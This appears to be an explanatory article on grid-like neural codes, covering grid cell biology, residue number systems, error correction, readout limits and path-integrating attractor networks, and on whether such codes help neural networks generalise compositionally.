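# Grid-like codes of abstract state spaces and compositional generalisation in neural networks

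## What grid-like codes and compositional generalisation are

Grid cells are neurons in the mammalian brain that fire at regularly repeating positions as an animal moves. The firing of one cell therefore can't identify the animal's position, but the combined firing of a few groups of cells whose patterns repeat at different distances can. A grid-like code is any representation that similarly represents each state by its position within several repeating patterns. Some neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers think that such a code also works for non-physical spaces, such as numbers or concepts, and that it could help artificial neural networks with compositional generalisation. A network generalises compositionally when it behaves correctly on new combinations of parts that each appeared in its training data.

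### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe recorded from single neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats and found cells that each fired when the rat was at a particular spot in the room. He concluded that these cells, now called place cells, together form a map. A place cell usually has one such spot, but sometimes has a few irregularly spaced ones. In 2005 a team led by May-Britt and Edvard Moser found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus and feeds into it. The Nobel Assembly (2014) awarded that year's prize in physiology or medicine to O'Keefe and the Mosers.

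The 2005 discovery of grid cells depended partly on the size of the box. Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded 211 cells from 14 rats, some of them running in a circular enclosure two metres across. In the smaller boxes used in earlier experiments, these cells had seemed simply to have several firing spots. In the large enclosure, each cell's spots fell on the corners of equilateral triangles that covered the whole floor. The distance between neighbouring spots ranged from 39 to 73 cm across cells, but varied by only about 3 cm within one cell's pattern. Larger enclosures contained more spots at the same density.

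The pattern persisted in total darkness, though it was somewhat blurred or displaced in most cells. Hafting and colleagues took this as a sign that the pattern is driven by path integration, in which the animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. Landmarks also fix where the pattern sits. When the experimenters moved a cue card a quarter of the way round the wall, the patterns of all 24 recorded cells turned with it.

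### Modules, periods and phases

Grid cells recorded at the same electrode had nearly the same spacing and orientation. Their lattices were shifted relative to one another, and the shifts were spread evenly, so a small group of neighbouring cells covered every position on the floor. Hafting and colleagues noted that the activity of such a group is much the same at every corner of the lattice, which makes positions one full spacing apart hard to distinguish. They suggested that the brain might use small differences in firing rate between the corners or, perhaps more efficiently, combine grids of different spacing.

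Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, showed that grid spacing changes in steps across the entorhinal cortex rather than smoothly, a question earlier work had left open. They recorded far more cells per animal than earlier studies had, with 968 grid cells in 15 rats and up to 186 in a single rat. In every rat, the spacings clustered at a few distinct values. Each rat had at most four or five clusters, and each cluster's spacing was on average 1.42 times that of the one below it. This ratio is close to the square root of two, so the area of the repeating hexagon roughly doubles from one cluster to the next.

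The clusters also behave as separate parts. Stensola and colleagues moved one wall of a square box inwards, shortening the box from 150 to 100 cm. The patterns of cells with the smallest spacing hardly changed, while those of cells with larger spacings compressed to fit the new box. Cells from the same cluster always responded alike.

A *module* is a group of units (neurons or their artificial counterparts in a network) that share one repeating pattern and differ only by a shift. The *period* of a module is the distance after which its pattern repeats, and the *phase* of a state is where it falls within that period. For whole numbers, the phase is the remainder after division by the period. If one module has period 2 and another has period 3, the number 4 has phases 0 and 1, and no other number from 0 to 5 has that pair. These two modules count as a grid-like code even though their patterns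 aren't hexagonal.

### Abstract state spaces

*How to build a cognitive map* (Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues, 2022) uses "state" to mean a particular configuration of the world. An abstract state space is a set of situations or items treated as positions, with moves that lead from one to another. A family tree is one, even though it has no distances in the ordinary sense, because "parent of" and "sibling of" are moves between people.

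A lamp might have two continuous dials, one for brightness and one that shifts the colour from cool to warm. Each setting is a point in a two-dimensional space, like a position on a floor, and turning a dial is a move through that space. As with walking, a move can be undone, and the order of moves doesn't affect where one ends up. Whittington and colleagues point to human brain imaging in which drawings of birds that varied in neck and leg length evoked a hexagonally symmetric signal in the entorhinal cortex, as if people were moving through a space of this kind.

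A place code labels each state with its own unit. Whittington and colleagues compare such separate identifiers with coordinates. Finding the shortest route with separate identifiers means searching from neighbour to neighbour, whereas subtracting the start coordinates from the goal coordinates gives the direction at once. A new location needs a new cell with new connections if identifiers are separate, but already has a label in a coordinate system. They class grid cells with coordinates, with the proviso that the labels eventually repeat.

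### Four tests of generalisation

In the classic example of compositional generalisation, someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) use it in *Compositionality decomposed* to introduce one of five separate tests. They argue that the long dispute over whether neural networks can generalise in this way is partly due to researchers meaning different things by "compositional". The terminology is still unsettled. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) notes that some of the five tests had existed earlier under other names, and *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) finds no agreed definition of the near-synonym "combinatorial generalisation".

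A definition of compositional generalisation has to require that the parts are familiar as well as that their combination is new. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) include both in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, where they describe the ability as recognising familiar parts in new contexts. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines newness formally, so that a small blue cube is a compositional test item if small blue cubes had zero probability in training. Taken alone, that condition also admits a cube in a colour the network has never seen in training, which is a different and usually harder problem.

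Work on grid-like codes uses at least four kinds of test, all of which can be illustrated with a lamp that has two dials. Suppose each dial has six settings, numbered 0 to 5, so the lamp has 36 states. A network receives a starting state and a list of turns, and must produce the resulting light. The experimenter trains it on 32 of the states and holds out the middle four, where each dial is set to 2 or 3.

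| Warmth \ Brightness | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| 4 | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| 3 | seen | seen | held out | held out | seen | seen |
| 2 | seen | seen | held out | held out | seen | seen |
| 1 | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| 0 | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen | seen |

The test covers the four missing states. Brightness 2 and warmth 2 both occurred in training, but never together. Handling such new combinations correctly is compositional generalisation in the strict sense, which Hupkes and colleagues call systematicity.

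In a test on a **shifted or rescaled region**, the settings move to 6 to 11 on both dials, or every number doubles so that the states spread from 0 to 10. Settings above 5 are themselves new, but the relations between states, such as "two steps brighter and one step warmer", stay the same after a shift and double in size after a rescaling. *Determinantal Point Process Attention Over Grid Cell Code Supports Out of Distribution Generalization* (Mondal, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) tests networks in this way, shifting the training region by up to nine times its width or stretching it by a factor of up to nine.

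**Longer inputs.** The network trains on lists of at most four turns and is tested on lists of forty. If the turns go back and forth, the lamp can stay within the settings seen in training, so that only the number of steps is new. Hupkes and colleagues call generalising to longer inputs productivity; others call it length generalisation. Current architectures often do badly at it. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026) reports that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reversed strings of 40 symbols without error after training on strings up to that length, but performed at chance by length 50.

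**New content.** The six-by-six layout and the moves stay the same, but the states are now drawings of birds, with neck length in place of brightness and leg length in place of warmth. No network could know in advance which drawing sits where. After seeing some of them, it could use what it learned from the lamp, for instance that one step up, one across, one down and one back return it to the starting point, to predict which bird it has already seen will appear at the end of a route it has never taken.

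These can overlap in practice. When the states are the positions of symbols in a string, position 41 is both a longer input and a shifted region. In the lamp example, the two are separate. All four also differ from the usual practice of testing on a random sample of held-out examples. Hupkes and colleagues report that on SCAN, a set of artificial navigation commands that Lake and Baroni published in 2018, networks were almost perfect on a random split of the data but did very poorly both on longer action sequences and on combinations involving words they had learned in isolation.

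### The hypothesis as three links

The idea that grid-like codes help networks generalise is really a chain of three claims, which can fail separately.

*Capacity* is the claim that the code can label many states with few units, which follows from arithmetic. In an example from He and Wu, modules of periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 use 28 units to distinguish 2,310 states, while a place code would need one unit per state.

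*Transfer* is the claim that what a network learns on some states carries over to others. A periodic code can help with this because its units repeat their activity across the space, so connections trained in one region receive familiar activity in another. In the lamp example, modules of periods 2 and 3 have the same phases at brightness 10 as at brightness 4. This helps if the answer depends only on relations between states, but it is harmful if the answer depends on the absolute setting, because another module then has to distinguish the two brightnesses.

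*Acquisition* is the claim that a learner can develop such a code and use it. An experiment can support transfer without establishing acquisition. Mondal and colleagues, for example, computed the grid code from a formula and gave it to their networks, assuming that earlier learning had produced it.

The lamp example shows why a code with high capacity does not necessarily support transfer. Covering both dials takes 4 units for the module of period 2 (two phases on one dial times two on the other) and 9 for the module of period 3, so 13 units label all 36 states. In a place code, the unit for the held-out state (2, 2) is silent throughout training, so the network learns nothing about what should follow from it. The grid-like code is better in one respect, because both units that fire at (2, 2) also fire at other states during training, which makes the held-out state a new combination of familiar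 phases.

But the network still has to work out the brightness from the combination of phases, and what a change in one phase means depends on the other. When the period-3 phase is 0, changing the period-2 phase from 0 to 1 raises the brightness from 0 to 3. When the period-3 phase is 1, the same change lowers it from 4 to 1. So no fixed weighting of the units can give the brightness, and the readout, the part of the network that turns the code into an answer, has to respond to the phases jointly. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, argues more generally that combinatorial codes require nonlinear processing, whereas reading a place code only requires checking whether the right cell is on. A nonlinear readout could fit the training data perfectly either by learning the two dials separately, in which case it would get the middle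 of the grid right, or by storing 32 unrelated answers.

Networks can fail to generalise to new combinations even when given a code that looks ideal for it. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained networks to draw a single blurred spot at a given horizontal and vertical position. As on the lamp grid, they held out a central block of positions, while every horizontal and every vertical value appeared in training. They also supplied a factorised code, in which separate groups of units carry the two coordinates, so the networks didn't have to discover the factors. The networks still largely failed in the held-out block. They drew several spots at once, overlaying training images that shared either the target's horizontal or its vertical position. Liang and colleagues traced the failure to the later layers, which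 mixed the two coordinates again.

This experiment shows that a clear and complete label for every state is not enough for compositional generalisation. It concerns factorised codes in general, so periodic ones could still do better. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the relationship between separated factors and compositional generalisation as unclear. Mondal and colleagues, who advocate the grid code, call it extremely useful "but not sufficient".

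He and Wu prove a version of the same point for longer inputs. Suppose a learner's answers depend on a quantity that keeps growing with the input, such as a position. For any size of training input, there is a second learner that behaves identically in every situation training can produce, but differently on some longer input. The two cannot be distinguished from the examples alone, however many distinct positions the code can label, so any preference for the right one has to come from how the learner uses the code.

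## How a few periodic modules label many states

For whole numbers, a grid-like code amounts to a *residue number system*, which computer engineers used before the discovery of grid cells. This system writes a number as a list of its remainders after division by a fixed set of periods. Burak, Brookings and Fiete (2006) proposed in *Triangular lattice neurons may implement an advanced numeral system* that the entorhinal cortex represents an animal's position in this way. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) worked out how many positions such a code can label, and what reading them requires, in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*.

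### The Chinese remainder theorem

Two modules with periods 3 and 4 have seven units between them. As the state counts up from 0, the phases run as follows.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phase, period 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Phase, period 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

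Every column is different, and at state 12 both phases return to 0. The seven units therefore label 12 states.

If no two periods share a factor greater than 1, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that each number from 0 up to one less than the product of the periods has a unique combination of remainders, and that every possible combination occurs. With periods 3 and 4, for example, two states that have the same phases in both modules differ by a multiple of both 3 and 4, and therefore of 12. Two different states between 0 and 11 differ by less than 12, so they cannot share both phases. There are only 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs of phases, so the 12 states use all of them.

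When periods share a factor, the code repeats at their least common multiple, which is smaller than their product. Modules with periods 4 and 6 use ten units but label only 12 states, so half of the 24 possible pairs of phases never occur.

The state can be recovered from its phases by multiplying the period-3 phase by 4 and the period-4 phase by 9, adding the products, and taking the remainder after division by 12. For example, phases 2 and 3 give 8 + 27 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 11. The multipliers work because 4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4, while 9 leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. The procedure is a weighted sum except for the last step, taking the remainder.

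With more modules, the number of units grows by addition and the number of states by multiplication.

| Periods | Units in the grid-like code | States labelled (and units in a place code) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 10 | 30 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 17 | 210 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 28 | 2,310 |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 | 41 | 30,030 |

The module of period 13 adds 13 units and makes the range 13 times longer, whereas 13 extra units in a place code would label 13 extra states.

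The periods can also be close together. In an example from Burak and colleagues, periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 label just over a million numbers with 80 units, and 1,000,000 has the phases 1, 10, 0, 9 and 11. Decimal notation is about as compact, but its digits stand for very different scales, so the leftmost digit of a six-digit number changes 100,000 times more slowly than the rightmost. In the residue system, all the phases change at similar rates, and each can update without carrying over to the next. Fiete and colleagues argue that similar periods suit the brain, because patterns whose sizes differ by several powers of ten would be hard for neural circuits to produce.

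### Capacity with blurred phases

The periods of real grid cells aren't whole numbers, and noisy neurons with broad firing spots indicate a phase only approximately. Both facts can drastically shrink the range. Fiete and colleagues take periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm, whose phases repeat exactly only after more than 23 metres. But after just 108 cm the phases are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 cm, so a reader who can resolve phases only to 1 cm would confuse this position with the starting point.

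No formula gives the range in such cases, so they computed it numerically for positions along a line. With 12 modules, periods from 30 to 74 cm, and phases resolved to a fifth of a period, the code labelled about 2 km of positions at a resolution of 6 cm. With 24 modules, it covered about 200,000 km. The growth is still exponential in the number of modules, though somewhat slower than in the whole-number case. They expected the same growth in two dimensions, and estimated that covering a square of 2 km by 2 km would take either about 50,000 grid cells or about 10 billion place cells. A rat's entorhinal cortex has roughly 100,000 neurons.

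The assumption of 12 modules now looks too high, since Stensola and colleagues later found at most four or five clusters of spacings in any one rat. With only the five shortest of the assumed periods (30, 34, 38, 42 and 46 cm), every phase returns to within a fifth of a period of its starting value after about 4.1 metres. That is about nine times the longest period, but far short of the 100 metres to 1 km over which rats forage. Finer phases would extend the range, and a module with thousands of neurons may well provide them. The exponential growth is mathematically sound, but how much of it a rat can use depends on how precisely its brain reads each phase.

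### Residue reading and nested reading

Residue-style decoding treats all modules equally and finds the one position that fits all their phases. The same kind of activity can also be decoded in a nested way, using modules with large periods to narrow down the position and modules with small periods to refine it. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012) analysed this nested decoding in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential*.

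For example, on a track one metre long, the coarsest module doesn't repeat and gives the position to within about 10 cm. The next module has a period of 30 cm, so its phase fits three or four places on the track, but only one is close to the first estimate. Choosing that one narrows the position to within about 3 cm. A third module with a period of 9 cm then narrows it to within about 1 cm.

In general, a module with period λ has a typical error of λ/√J, where J measures how precisely the module's neurons determine the phase. The next period should be C·λ/√J, where C is a safety factor greater than 1 (in the track example, √J is 10 and C is 3). Each extra module multiplies the precision (the inverse of the squared error) by J/C². In a place code with a fixed tuning width, precision grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

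Mathis and colleagues simulated noisy neurons in a three-dimensional space, with 512 cells per module. The error fell with each added module when the safety factor C was 20, as the theory predicts. When C was 1, adding modules did not reduce the error, because the coarsest module's error was larger than the next module's period and so could not identify which repetition of that period was correct.

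Under nested reading, extra modules give finer resolution over a range no longer than the largest period, whereas under residue reading they can extend the range far beyond that period. The two readings also predict different effects of brain damage. Burak and colleagues point out that losing the finest modules in a nested scheme should destroy fine position estimates but leave coarse ones intact. Under residue reading, an animal with spare modules could lose a few without harm, but past some point its estimates should fail suddenly at every scale.

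Testing this requires arenas larger than the largest period. Rats can find their way home without external cues after wandering in enclosures about 2 metres across, but Fiete and colleagues note that this isn't conclusive. Over such short distances, similar phases still mean nearby positions, so the brain may not need to combine the modules as residues for homing.

### The ratio between periods

If the brain uses a nested code, some ratios between successive periods require fewer neurons than others. In *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015) looked for the arrangement that needs the fewest neurons for a given range and resolution.

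In an idealised calculation, each period is *r* times the next smaller one. In two dimensions, a module then needs a number of cells proportional to *r*², because its firing spots have to be small enough to single out one repetition of the next smaller module. The number of modules needed to get from the coarsest scale to the finest is proportional to 1/ln *r*. A larger ratio therefore means fewer modules but more cells in each, and the total number of cells, which is proportional to *r*²/ln *r*, is lowest when *r* is the square root of *e*, about 1.65.

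For more realistic neurons, Wei and colleagues predict a triangular lattice and a ratio between 1.4 and 1.7. Their theory makes few assumptions, yet early measurements fell in this range, including the average of 1.42 that Stensola and colleagues reported.

The match is less convincing now. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* says it is unclear whether the ratio between neighbouring modules is constant, partly because recording several modules at once is difficult. Models of how the grid system develops predict ratios that vary between pairs of modules, and these predictions also appear to fit the measurements. *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells* reports that some analyses trace the code's efficiency to precisely tuned periods, while others find that performance hardly depends on them. The measured ratios are therefore weak evidence that the brain reads the code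 in the nested way.

### Errors and how spare modules correct them

With residue reading, a small error in one phase can produce a large error in the state. For example, modules of periods 5 and 7 label 35 states, and state 17 has phases 2 and 3. If a reader mistakes the second phase for 4, the result is state 32, because 32 is the only number below 35 that leaves remainders of 2 and 4. This one-step error moves the estimate by 15 states, whereas an error of one unit in an ordered place code would move it by one.

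The size of these jumps can also help reveal errors if the network uses only part of the available range. Suppose a module of period 9 extends the range to 315 states, but the network still uses only states 0 to 34. State 17 now has phases 2, 3 and 8. The same slip gives 2, 4 and 8, which is the label of state 242. Since that state is never used, the reader can tell that something went wrong.

One spare module isn't enough to repair the error, though. The natural method is to ignore each module in turn and check whether the other two give a state in the permitted range. Ignoring the faulty module, which has period 7, gives the correct state, 17. But ignoring the module of period 9 gives 32, which is also permitted, so the reader can't tell which is correct.

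Two spare modules make it possible to correct an error in one phase. Fiete and colleagues use periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22, which together can label 106,590 positions, for an animal that stays between positions 0 and 250. Any two of these modules would be enough to cover that range. Position 200 has phases 5, 13, 10 and 2. If one phase is wrong, decoding all four gives a position thousands of steps away. Leaving out a correct phase still gives a position outside the permitted range, while leaving out the wrong one gives 200. This correction requires limiting the code to 251 of the positions it could otherwise label.

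Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) extended this argument to noisy neurons and continuously varying positions. They found that a grid code lets an ideal observer estimate position far more accurately than the known sensory and motor codes do, and that a simple neural network can correct the errors. They attributed the strong error correction to the repetition of the firing pattern rather than the exact shape of each firing spot. Fiete, Schwab and Tran (2014), in *A binary Hopfield network with 1/log(n) information rate*, proposed another decoder for a grid code with spare modules. It uses a Hopfield network, which stores patterns and settles from a damaged pattern into a stored one. A neural circuit can therefore feasibly correct errors, but this depends on leaving much of the code's capacity unused.

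### Holding a position in memory

A network may also need to store a position for some time despite noise in its neurons. In many models, a bump of activity on a ring or line of neurons marks the position, and noise makes the bump drift. Modellers can hold the bump in place by giving it a limited number of stable points, but if they space these closely for finer resolution, noise moves the bump from one to the next.

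Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, showed that this trade-off is most severe for place-like codes, and that periodic codes can avoid it. They explain this by counting how often neurons switch on or off as the position moves along a track. In a place code, each neuron switches on once and off once, so *N* neurons make at most 2*N* switches. Adding resting places therefore leaves fewer switches between neighbouring ones, which makes them easier to confuse. A periodic neuron switches many times, so the network can have more resting places without making neighbouring ones more alike.

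In simulations by Cotteret and colleagues, 4,096 neurons held a position on a one-metre track to millimetre resolution. They did so even with fixed noise in the connections about as large as the connection strengths, and random disturbances to a tenth of the neurons at every step. The drift fell slightly more slowly than the counting argument predicts, which Cotteret and colleagues attribute to interference between the larger number of stored states.

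Their code is grid-like in a looser sense than the brain's. It divides the neurons into small blocks, each with its own randomly drawn period. A network of 4,096 neurons with eight per block has 512 blocks, while a rat has only a handful of modules. The counting argument also requires each neuron to have many firing spots, but they don't have to be evenly spaced, so irregular codes of this kind should benefit too. The result is a good argument against using place-like codes to store precise positions, but a weaker one for grids in particular.

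### Why picking out one state takes a nonlinear readout

So far, "reading" the code has meant any calculation that recovers the state. The simplest readout in a neural network is linear, which means it multiplies each unit's activity by a fixed weight and adds the results. A linear readout can't pick out a single state from a grid-like code.

The code with periods 3 and 4 shows why. States 0 and 1 have phases (0, 0) and (1, 1), while states 4 and 9 have phases (1, 0) and (0, 1). Between them, states 0 and 1 activate exactly the same four units as states 4 and 9. Whatever the weights, therefore,

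output(0) + output(1) = output(4) + output(9).

A detector for state 0 should give 1 for state 0 and 0 for the other three, which would make the left side 1 and the right side 0. As with the lamp's brightness, a linear readout can't give the state's value either.

Distance is hard to read for the same reason. Fiete and colleagues point out that with periods 17, 18 and 19, position 16 has phases (16, 16, 16) and position 5,813 has phases (16, 17, 18). The phases are almost the same, but the positions are near opposite ends of the range. Fiete and colleagues conclude that computing distances over long ranges would take a dedicated network with feedback connections or several layers.

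A threshold unit, which fires only when its summed input is high enough, solves part of the problem. If it receives one input from phase 0 of each module and needs both to be active, it responds to state 0 alone. In *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs*, Yim, Sadun and colleagues (2021) modelled hippocampal place cells as threshold units of this kind and proved that they can single out any one state.

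The same units can't pick out every possible set of states. To fire only at states 0 and 1, a unit would need both outputs on the left of the equation to exceed the threshold and both on the right to fall short of it, which is impossible because the two sides are equal. There are 4,096 ways to assign "fire" or "don't fire" to the 12 states, and one threshold unit can produce 1,066 of them, according to the counting formula of Yim and colleagues.

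They also calculated the longest run of consecutive states over which a threshold unit reading the grid-like code can produce every assignment. When no two periods share a factor, its length is the sum of the periods, minus the number of modules, plus 1. For periods 3 and 4, this is 6 of the 12 states. For periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, it is 24 of the 2,310. A threshold unit reading a place code could produce any assignment over all 2,310. The grid-like code thus needs far fewer units than the place code to label the states, but each output unit reading it can produce far fewer of the possible assignments.

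This lack of freedom affects learning. When Yim and colleagues changed a simulated place cell's weights so that it fired at one new spot on a 20-metre track, other firing spots appeared or vanished at a rate of about 0.2 per metre, or roughly four along the track. These changes tended to occur at distances where the grid inputs nearly repeat. Learning at one position did transfer to others, but the resulting changes were unintended.

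Something similar happens when a network must give an answer for a state missing from its training data. Suppose it has learned the right answers for states 1, 4 and 9 but has not been trained on state 0. With a linear readout, the equation determines its answer for state 0, and that answer is right only if the task obeys the same equation. A more flexible readout could have one threshold unit for each state, feeding an output layer that can give any answer for any state. But this turns the grid-like code back into a place code, so training on the other states gives the network no information about state 0.

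## Why one movement rule serves every position

A grid-like code is easy to update, although it is awkward to read a position from it. Path integration, which means adding up one's own moves, requires only updates, and each module can make them separately.

In the code with periods 3 and 4, a move of five states forward advances the first phase by 2 and the second by 1, the remainders when 5 is divided by 3 and by 4. From state 2, with phases (2, 2), this gives (1, 3), the label of state 7. From state 6, with phases (0, 2), it gives (2, 3), the label of state 11. The shift is the same in both cases, and each module can be updated without using the other's phase. A network can therefore keep the right label through a long series of moves without decoding which state it stands for.

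### Three codes on the same step

The 2026 review by William Dorrell and James Whittington, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, attributes this ease of updating to *translation symmetry*, which means that the cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. The review compares three codes on the same step.

In a place code, the active cell and the step together determine the next active cell. In an irregular code, each cell fires at several scattered positions and the combination of active cells identifies the position, so a few cells can label many positions. But the cell that should fire next depends on which of an active cell's positions the animal is at, so the network has to respond to the whole combination. A cell in a grid module also fires at several positions, but the active cell and the step determine the next active cell in the same way at all of them.

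The difference is large even for the small code with periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The irregular code in the table uses the same labels as the grid-like code but assigns them to states at random.

| Code for 2,310 states | Units | Links needed for "one step forward" | Each link depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place code | 2,310 | 2,310 | one active unit |
| Irregular code | 28 | up to 2,310 | a combination of five units |
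| Grid-like code | 28 | 28 | one active unit |

The irregular code has exactly the same capacity as the grid-like one, so what the grid adds here is the short list of links.

### A circuit that shifts the pattern

The leading model of how neurons carry out the shift is the *continuous attractor network*, whose connections hold activity in one of a continuous range of stable patterns. The simplest example is a ring of neurons that represents the direction an animal is facing. Neurons with similar preferred directions support each other's activity, so the ring settles into a single bump of activity. The bump can rest anywhere on the ring only if the pattern of connections is the same all the way round. For example, *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* notes that the neurons for north and north-east should be connected as strongly as those for south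 and south-west.

Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated a two-dimensional version. Each neuron on a square sheet inhibits a ring of neurons around it, while a broad input excites the whole sheet. The activity breaks up into bumps that form a triangular lattice. Away from the edges, every shifted version of this lattice is equally stable.

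The lattice can move because each neuron has a preferred direction and receives extra input when the animal heads that way. The neuron's outgoing connections are centred a few neurons away from it in that direction. When the animal stands still, neurons with opposite preferences push equally hard and the lattice stays put. When the animal runs east, the east-preferring neurons receive more input and the whole lattice slides east at a rate proportional to the animal's speed. Each neuron fires when a bump passes over it, which happens at regular distances in the room.

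The simulated network, a sheet of 128 by 128 neurons with opposite edges joined, followed a rat's recorded path for about 20 minutes and 260 metres. Its error stayed below 15 cm, compared with a grid period of about 48 cm. Burak and Fiete estimated that such networks with noisy neurons could track position accurately for at most about 10 to 100 metres, or 1 to 10 minutes. A network with unjoined edges also worked, but only with careful tuning of the inputs near the edges.

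The model requires neurons that fire on a lattice of positions but only when the animal faces a particular way, and the entorhinal cortex contains such neurons. Dorrell and Whittington cite estimates of the connections between these neurons and ordinary grid cells, and the estimates match the shifted pattern in the model.

### The condition on the code

Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, express the idea of a single movement rule as an equation:

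g(x + d) = W(d) g(x).

Here g(x) is the list of unit activities at position x, d is a move, and W(d) is a matrix of connection weights. The matrix can depend on the move but not on the position. Dorrell and colleagues call a code *actionable* if it meets this condition, because it represents the effects of actions as well as position.

A code can give every state a different label and still fail the condition. With periods 3 and 4, states 0 and 1 together activate the same units as states 4 and 9. A matrix can't turn the same total input into two different outputs, so if one matrix moves every state one step forward, states 1 and 2 must together activate the same units as states 5 and 10. They do in this code, but not if the labels of states 2 and 3 are swapped. All 12 labels are still different after the swap, but states 1 and 2 now activate phases 0 and 1 of the period-3 module, while states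 5 and 10 activate phases 1 and 2. No single matrix can then move every state one step forward.

Sines and cosines do meet the condition. Suppose two units represent an angle θ by the values cos(nθ) and sin(nθ), where n is a whole number of cycles per full turn. After a turn of d, their values are

cos(n(θ + d)) = cos(nd) cos(nθ) − sin(nd) sin(nθ)

sin(n(θ + d)) = sin(nd) cos(nθ) + cos(nd) sin(nθ).

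The weights cos(nd) and sin(nd) depend only on the move. Together they form a rotation matrix, which turns the pair of activities through the angle nd.

If activity has to stay within limits, such rotations are essentially the only option. Two moves in a row must have the same effect as the combined move, so repeating a move means multiplying by the same matrix each time. If that matrix stretched some part of the activity, the part would grow without limit as the moves went on. If it shrank some part, the same would happen when the moves ran backwards. This leaves only parts that stay constant and parts that rotate. Each rotating part takes up two dimensions of the activity and the constant part takes up one, so *N* units have room for fewer than *N*/2 frequencies. Dorrell and colleagues derive this from the Peter–Weyl theorem, which describes how such families of matrices break down into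 simple blocks. Their general form for the code is

g(x) = a₀ + Σ [aₖ sin(k·x) + bₖ cos(k·x)],

where the sum runs over fewer than *N*/2 frequencies k.

The argument for a periodic code depends on limits on activity as well as the movement rule. Ordinary coordinates also have a movement rule that works everywhere, since a move of d adds d to the coordinate. Dorrell and colleagues exclude them because firing rates can't be negative or grow without bound. Artificial units without those limits could use plain coordinates instead.

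In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion about the shape that a module's activity traces out. Moves on a plane add up to the same result in any order, and neural activity is bounded. The only continuous, connected shapes that fit both facts are tori, which include the circle and the surface of a doughnut. Recordings from grid modules show the doughnut shape. But the argument doesn't explain why the firing patterns are hexagonal. When Xu and colleagues built a network with activity confined to a torus, it produced hexagonal patterns only at intermediate torus sizes. Smaller tori gave diffuse patterns, and larger ones gave square-like ones.

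### What the rule saves a learner

Suppose a network with periods 3 and 4 has to learn, from examples, a matrix that moves it one step forward. Each of the 12 labels is a weighted sum of the labels for states 0 to 5, so any matrix that gets the steps from those six states right also gets the other six right. With periods 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the first 24 steps determine the remaining 2,286. With a place code, the network would need an example of every step.

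A single movement rule also serves every position in two dimensions. In an example from Dorrell and colleagues, an agent that has stepped north, east and south can infer that a step west leads home, even if it has never taken that route. *MapFormer* (2025) builds the same equation into a machine-learning model, which computes a matrix from each action in its input and uses that matrix to update an internal position.

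This is transfer, but only of the movement rule. A network that also has to answer questions about its new position still needs a readout that works there. A trained network also may not learn the simple rule. Pettersen, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Exponential Map Models as an Interpretable Framework for Generating Neural Spatial Representations*, point out that trained networks are not guaranteed to path-integrate correctly beyond their training data. They avoid the problem by constructing the matrices directly instead of training.

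### The most efficient code that can path-integrate

Many theorists have explained grid cells as an efficient code for position, one that distinguishes positions as well as possible with limited neural activity. Dorrell and Whittington argue that efficiency can't be the whole explanation. Because the cells in a module share a lattice, their combined activity is the same at positions one full period apart. Rotating or stretching each cell's lattice separately would usually improve the code, but it would destroy the shared movement rule.

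Computer models support this point. Several models optimised only for efficient coding produce hexagonal patterns, but these fall into two groups whose orientations differ by about 30 degrees, which experimenters don't observe in real modules. When modellers also require path integration, the patterns share one orientation.

Dorrell and Whittington then compare the best codes with and without a requirement to support path integration, and with a linear or nonlinear objective for scoring them. A linear objective keeps rewarding the code for separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. The nonlinear objective gives almost no further reward once two positions differ by more than a set amount, so it favours codes that separate the positions most likely to be confused. When neurons are scarce, the best codes are as follows.

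| Objective | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | place cells | one module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | irregular cells with several firing spots | several modules of grid cells |

They conclude that grid cells are "the most efficient path-integrating code for space", while irregular cells with several firing spots are the most efficient code overall. They know of only two models in which several modules are the best solution without being built in, and both use this nonlinear objective.

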